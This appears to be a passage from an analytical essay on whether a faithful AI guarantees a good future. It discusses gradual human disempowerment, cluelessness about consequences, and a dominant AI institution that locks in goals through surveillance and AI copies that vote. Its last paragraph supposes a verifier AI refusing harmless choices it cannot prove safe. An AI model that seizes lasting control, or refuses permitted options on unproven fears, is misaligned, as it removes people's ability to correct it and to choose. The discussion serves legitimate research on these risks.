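Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. If they then demanded more direct democracy to control the government, its policies would depend more on public opinion, which AI-generated media might shape. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can happen even while each AI follows the goals it was given, so the agent guarantee could hold for every AI throughout.

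Critics reply that somebody would own the AI companies and collect the profits. If faithful AIs advised the shareholders, the shareholders could invest as well as anyone, so a few people would probably hold enormous power. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it wouldn't disempower all of humanity. Defenders answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Somebody who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but she couldn't if nobody needed human labour. Formal ownership may also give little control, just as Britain's tax authority works in the King's name but he doesn't decide how to spend the money.

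The history of the monarchy also supports the critics, because kings rarely gave up their power without noticing. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed. People with power usually defend it, so a quiet transfer to AI would be unusual. But which side is right makes little difference to a proof that humanity fares well, because a world in which a thousand shareholders own everything would also violate the premise about institutions.

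Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to what it does. Even a sound bank fails if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He likewise expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval before such AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

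The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that it may backfire. But Jedlička is right that people who foresee a loss of power may organise against it. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though it doesn't make a good future easier to prove. A world model would have to cover both the possibility that protests restore human control and the possibility that they start a war between countries with automated armies and countries without them.

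### What the AI's best knowledge is worth

In Yudkowsky's informal version of the agent guarantee, the AI tries "to the best of its knowledge". The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nobody knows enough about the overall consequences of an action to judge it by them. In his main example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the bandit's one act of mercy leads to millions of deaths. The argument has four steps:

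1. Many ordinary actions affect who is born, because a small change in timing leads to a different child.
2. Those people affect others, so the consequences spread through all later generations.
3. The consequences that anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
4. So we have almost no idea which of our actions has the best consequences overall.

The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to a dictator, but so might killing her, and the bandit had no reason to think one more likely than the other. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the two as equally likely. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended the reply for cases like this, which she calls *simple* cluelessness. When someone decides whether to help an old lady across the road, the remote possible effects of helping and of not helping mirror each other, so he can ignore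 them.

But Greaves thinks the reply fails for what she calls *complex* cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects the size of the future population. A larger population might bring more inventions, or more strain on the environment, and experts have evidence for both. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the total effect is good, and one person may be unable to settle on a single estimate.

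Simple cluelessness probably applies to a superintelligence too, at least where errors grow as fast as they do in weather forecasts. The AI can still choose sensibly, but we can infer little about the outcome from its choice. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 1, and its remote effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The action is correct in expectation, but the chance that it makes the world better is only 50.4%. Over 10,000 such actions with independent remote effects, the chance that the total is positive rises to 84%. If one war could wipe out the benefits of all 10,000, the effects are not independent, and taking more actions helps much less.

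A superintelligence might resolve many cases of complex cluelessness, because part of the difficulty is that people haven't collected or understood enough evidence. It could settle questions about population that have divided economists for decades. But its own inventions would raise new questions for which there is no data. Suppose its estimates of the total value of an anti-ageing drug range from −50 to +80, while withholding the drug is worth 0. The rule "take the action with the highest score" then doesn't determine what to do. The designers could make the agent guarantee well defined again by having the AI use the midpoint, +15, but the AI would then release the drug because of an arbitrary convention.

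Both arguments still allow confidence about some things in the distant future. The bandit's mercy mattered so much because nobody stopped Hitler. A government able to disarm any would-be dictator could stop him without knowing who his ancestors were.

### A single AI that steers the future

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, or honour a particular religion. They call an important feature of the future "locked in" once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain.

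A small calculation shows how much steering could help, as it does for a ship on autopilot. Let *d* be the distance between the world and the institution's goal. Suppose that *d* doubles every decade if nobody intervenes, that the institution then removes three quarters of it, and that new events add at most 1. The distance after the next decade is at most

2*d* × ¼ + 1 = *d*/2 + 1.

If *d* starts at 2 or less, it never exceeds 2. Without the corrections, an initial distance of 1 would grow to 1,024 within a century, even if no new events occurred.

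The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **Capable AI.** AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so the institution doesn't need human supporters who might desert it.
- **Alignment.** Somebody can build AIs that pursue the institution's goal. Finnveden and colleagues consider this easier than the usual alignment problem because human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban more capable rivals.
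- **Stability.** The goal survives while the AIs keep learning, or the institution notices when it doesn't.
- **Dominance.** The institution has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it.
- **No stronger outsiders.** It doesn't meet an alien civilisation that can defeat it.

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of alignment and stability than of the institution's ability to store its goals and defend itself. To prevent drift, they suggest regularly resetting AIs to an earlier state and letting several copies vote. If each of 11 copies has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about one in two billion. This protects against random changes, but not against an argument that persuades every copy. A cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, in the extreme case by halting all progress in philosophy and technology.

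They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* is more doubtful about lock-in. It counts the idea among the weakest parts of its author's earlier argument that this century could shape the future for billions of years, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

An institution could also last without any people in it. Finnveden and colleagues explain that an AI civilisation wouldn't need humans for anything, so a pandemic wouldn't threaten it. Proving that the institution survives therefore doesn't prove that humanity does, unless human survival is part of the goal.

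A single dominant AI has a clear advantage in the step from a well-behaved AI to a good future, because it has enough influence by assumption and nobody can undo what it does. If it served all ten owners in the earlier example, it would forbid the action that does them 2 units of harm in total and 1 unit of good. But it also matters much more that its criterion is right, because nobody could correct a dominant AI against its will. When there are many AIs, the others may be able to limit the damage from one with a bad criterion.

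### The cost in freedom to change course

A dominant institution would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. In the most extreme form of surveillance that Finnveden and colleagues consider short of replacing everybody, each person has their own AI watching them all the time. They cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for hardware that probably matches the computing power of a human brain. Watching eight billion people would then cost roughly $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output at the time. But they report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After one decade at the faster rate, the cost would be about $2.3 trillion a year. They expect much less surveillance to be enough.

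The institution can leave some details of how people live open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could resist all changes except those from sources that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. People could still change course, but this would make the future harder to predict. If they voted on ten yes-or-no questions every century, each century would have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and an outcome guarantee would have to hold for all of them.

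The institution could instead block only the paths that lead to extinction. If there were 24 of these, people would keep 1,000 of the 1,024 paths, or 9.97 of their 10 bits of choice. Almost everyone would accept that loss in exchange for survival. But the AI would need a very accurate world model to identify the 24 paths. A verifier that requires proof would block every path it can't prove safe, and if it could prove only four of them safe, people would keep two bits. They could ask for the other paths back, but if those paths count as possible extinctions in the proof, the AI would have to refuse, even if they were harmless.
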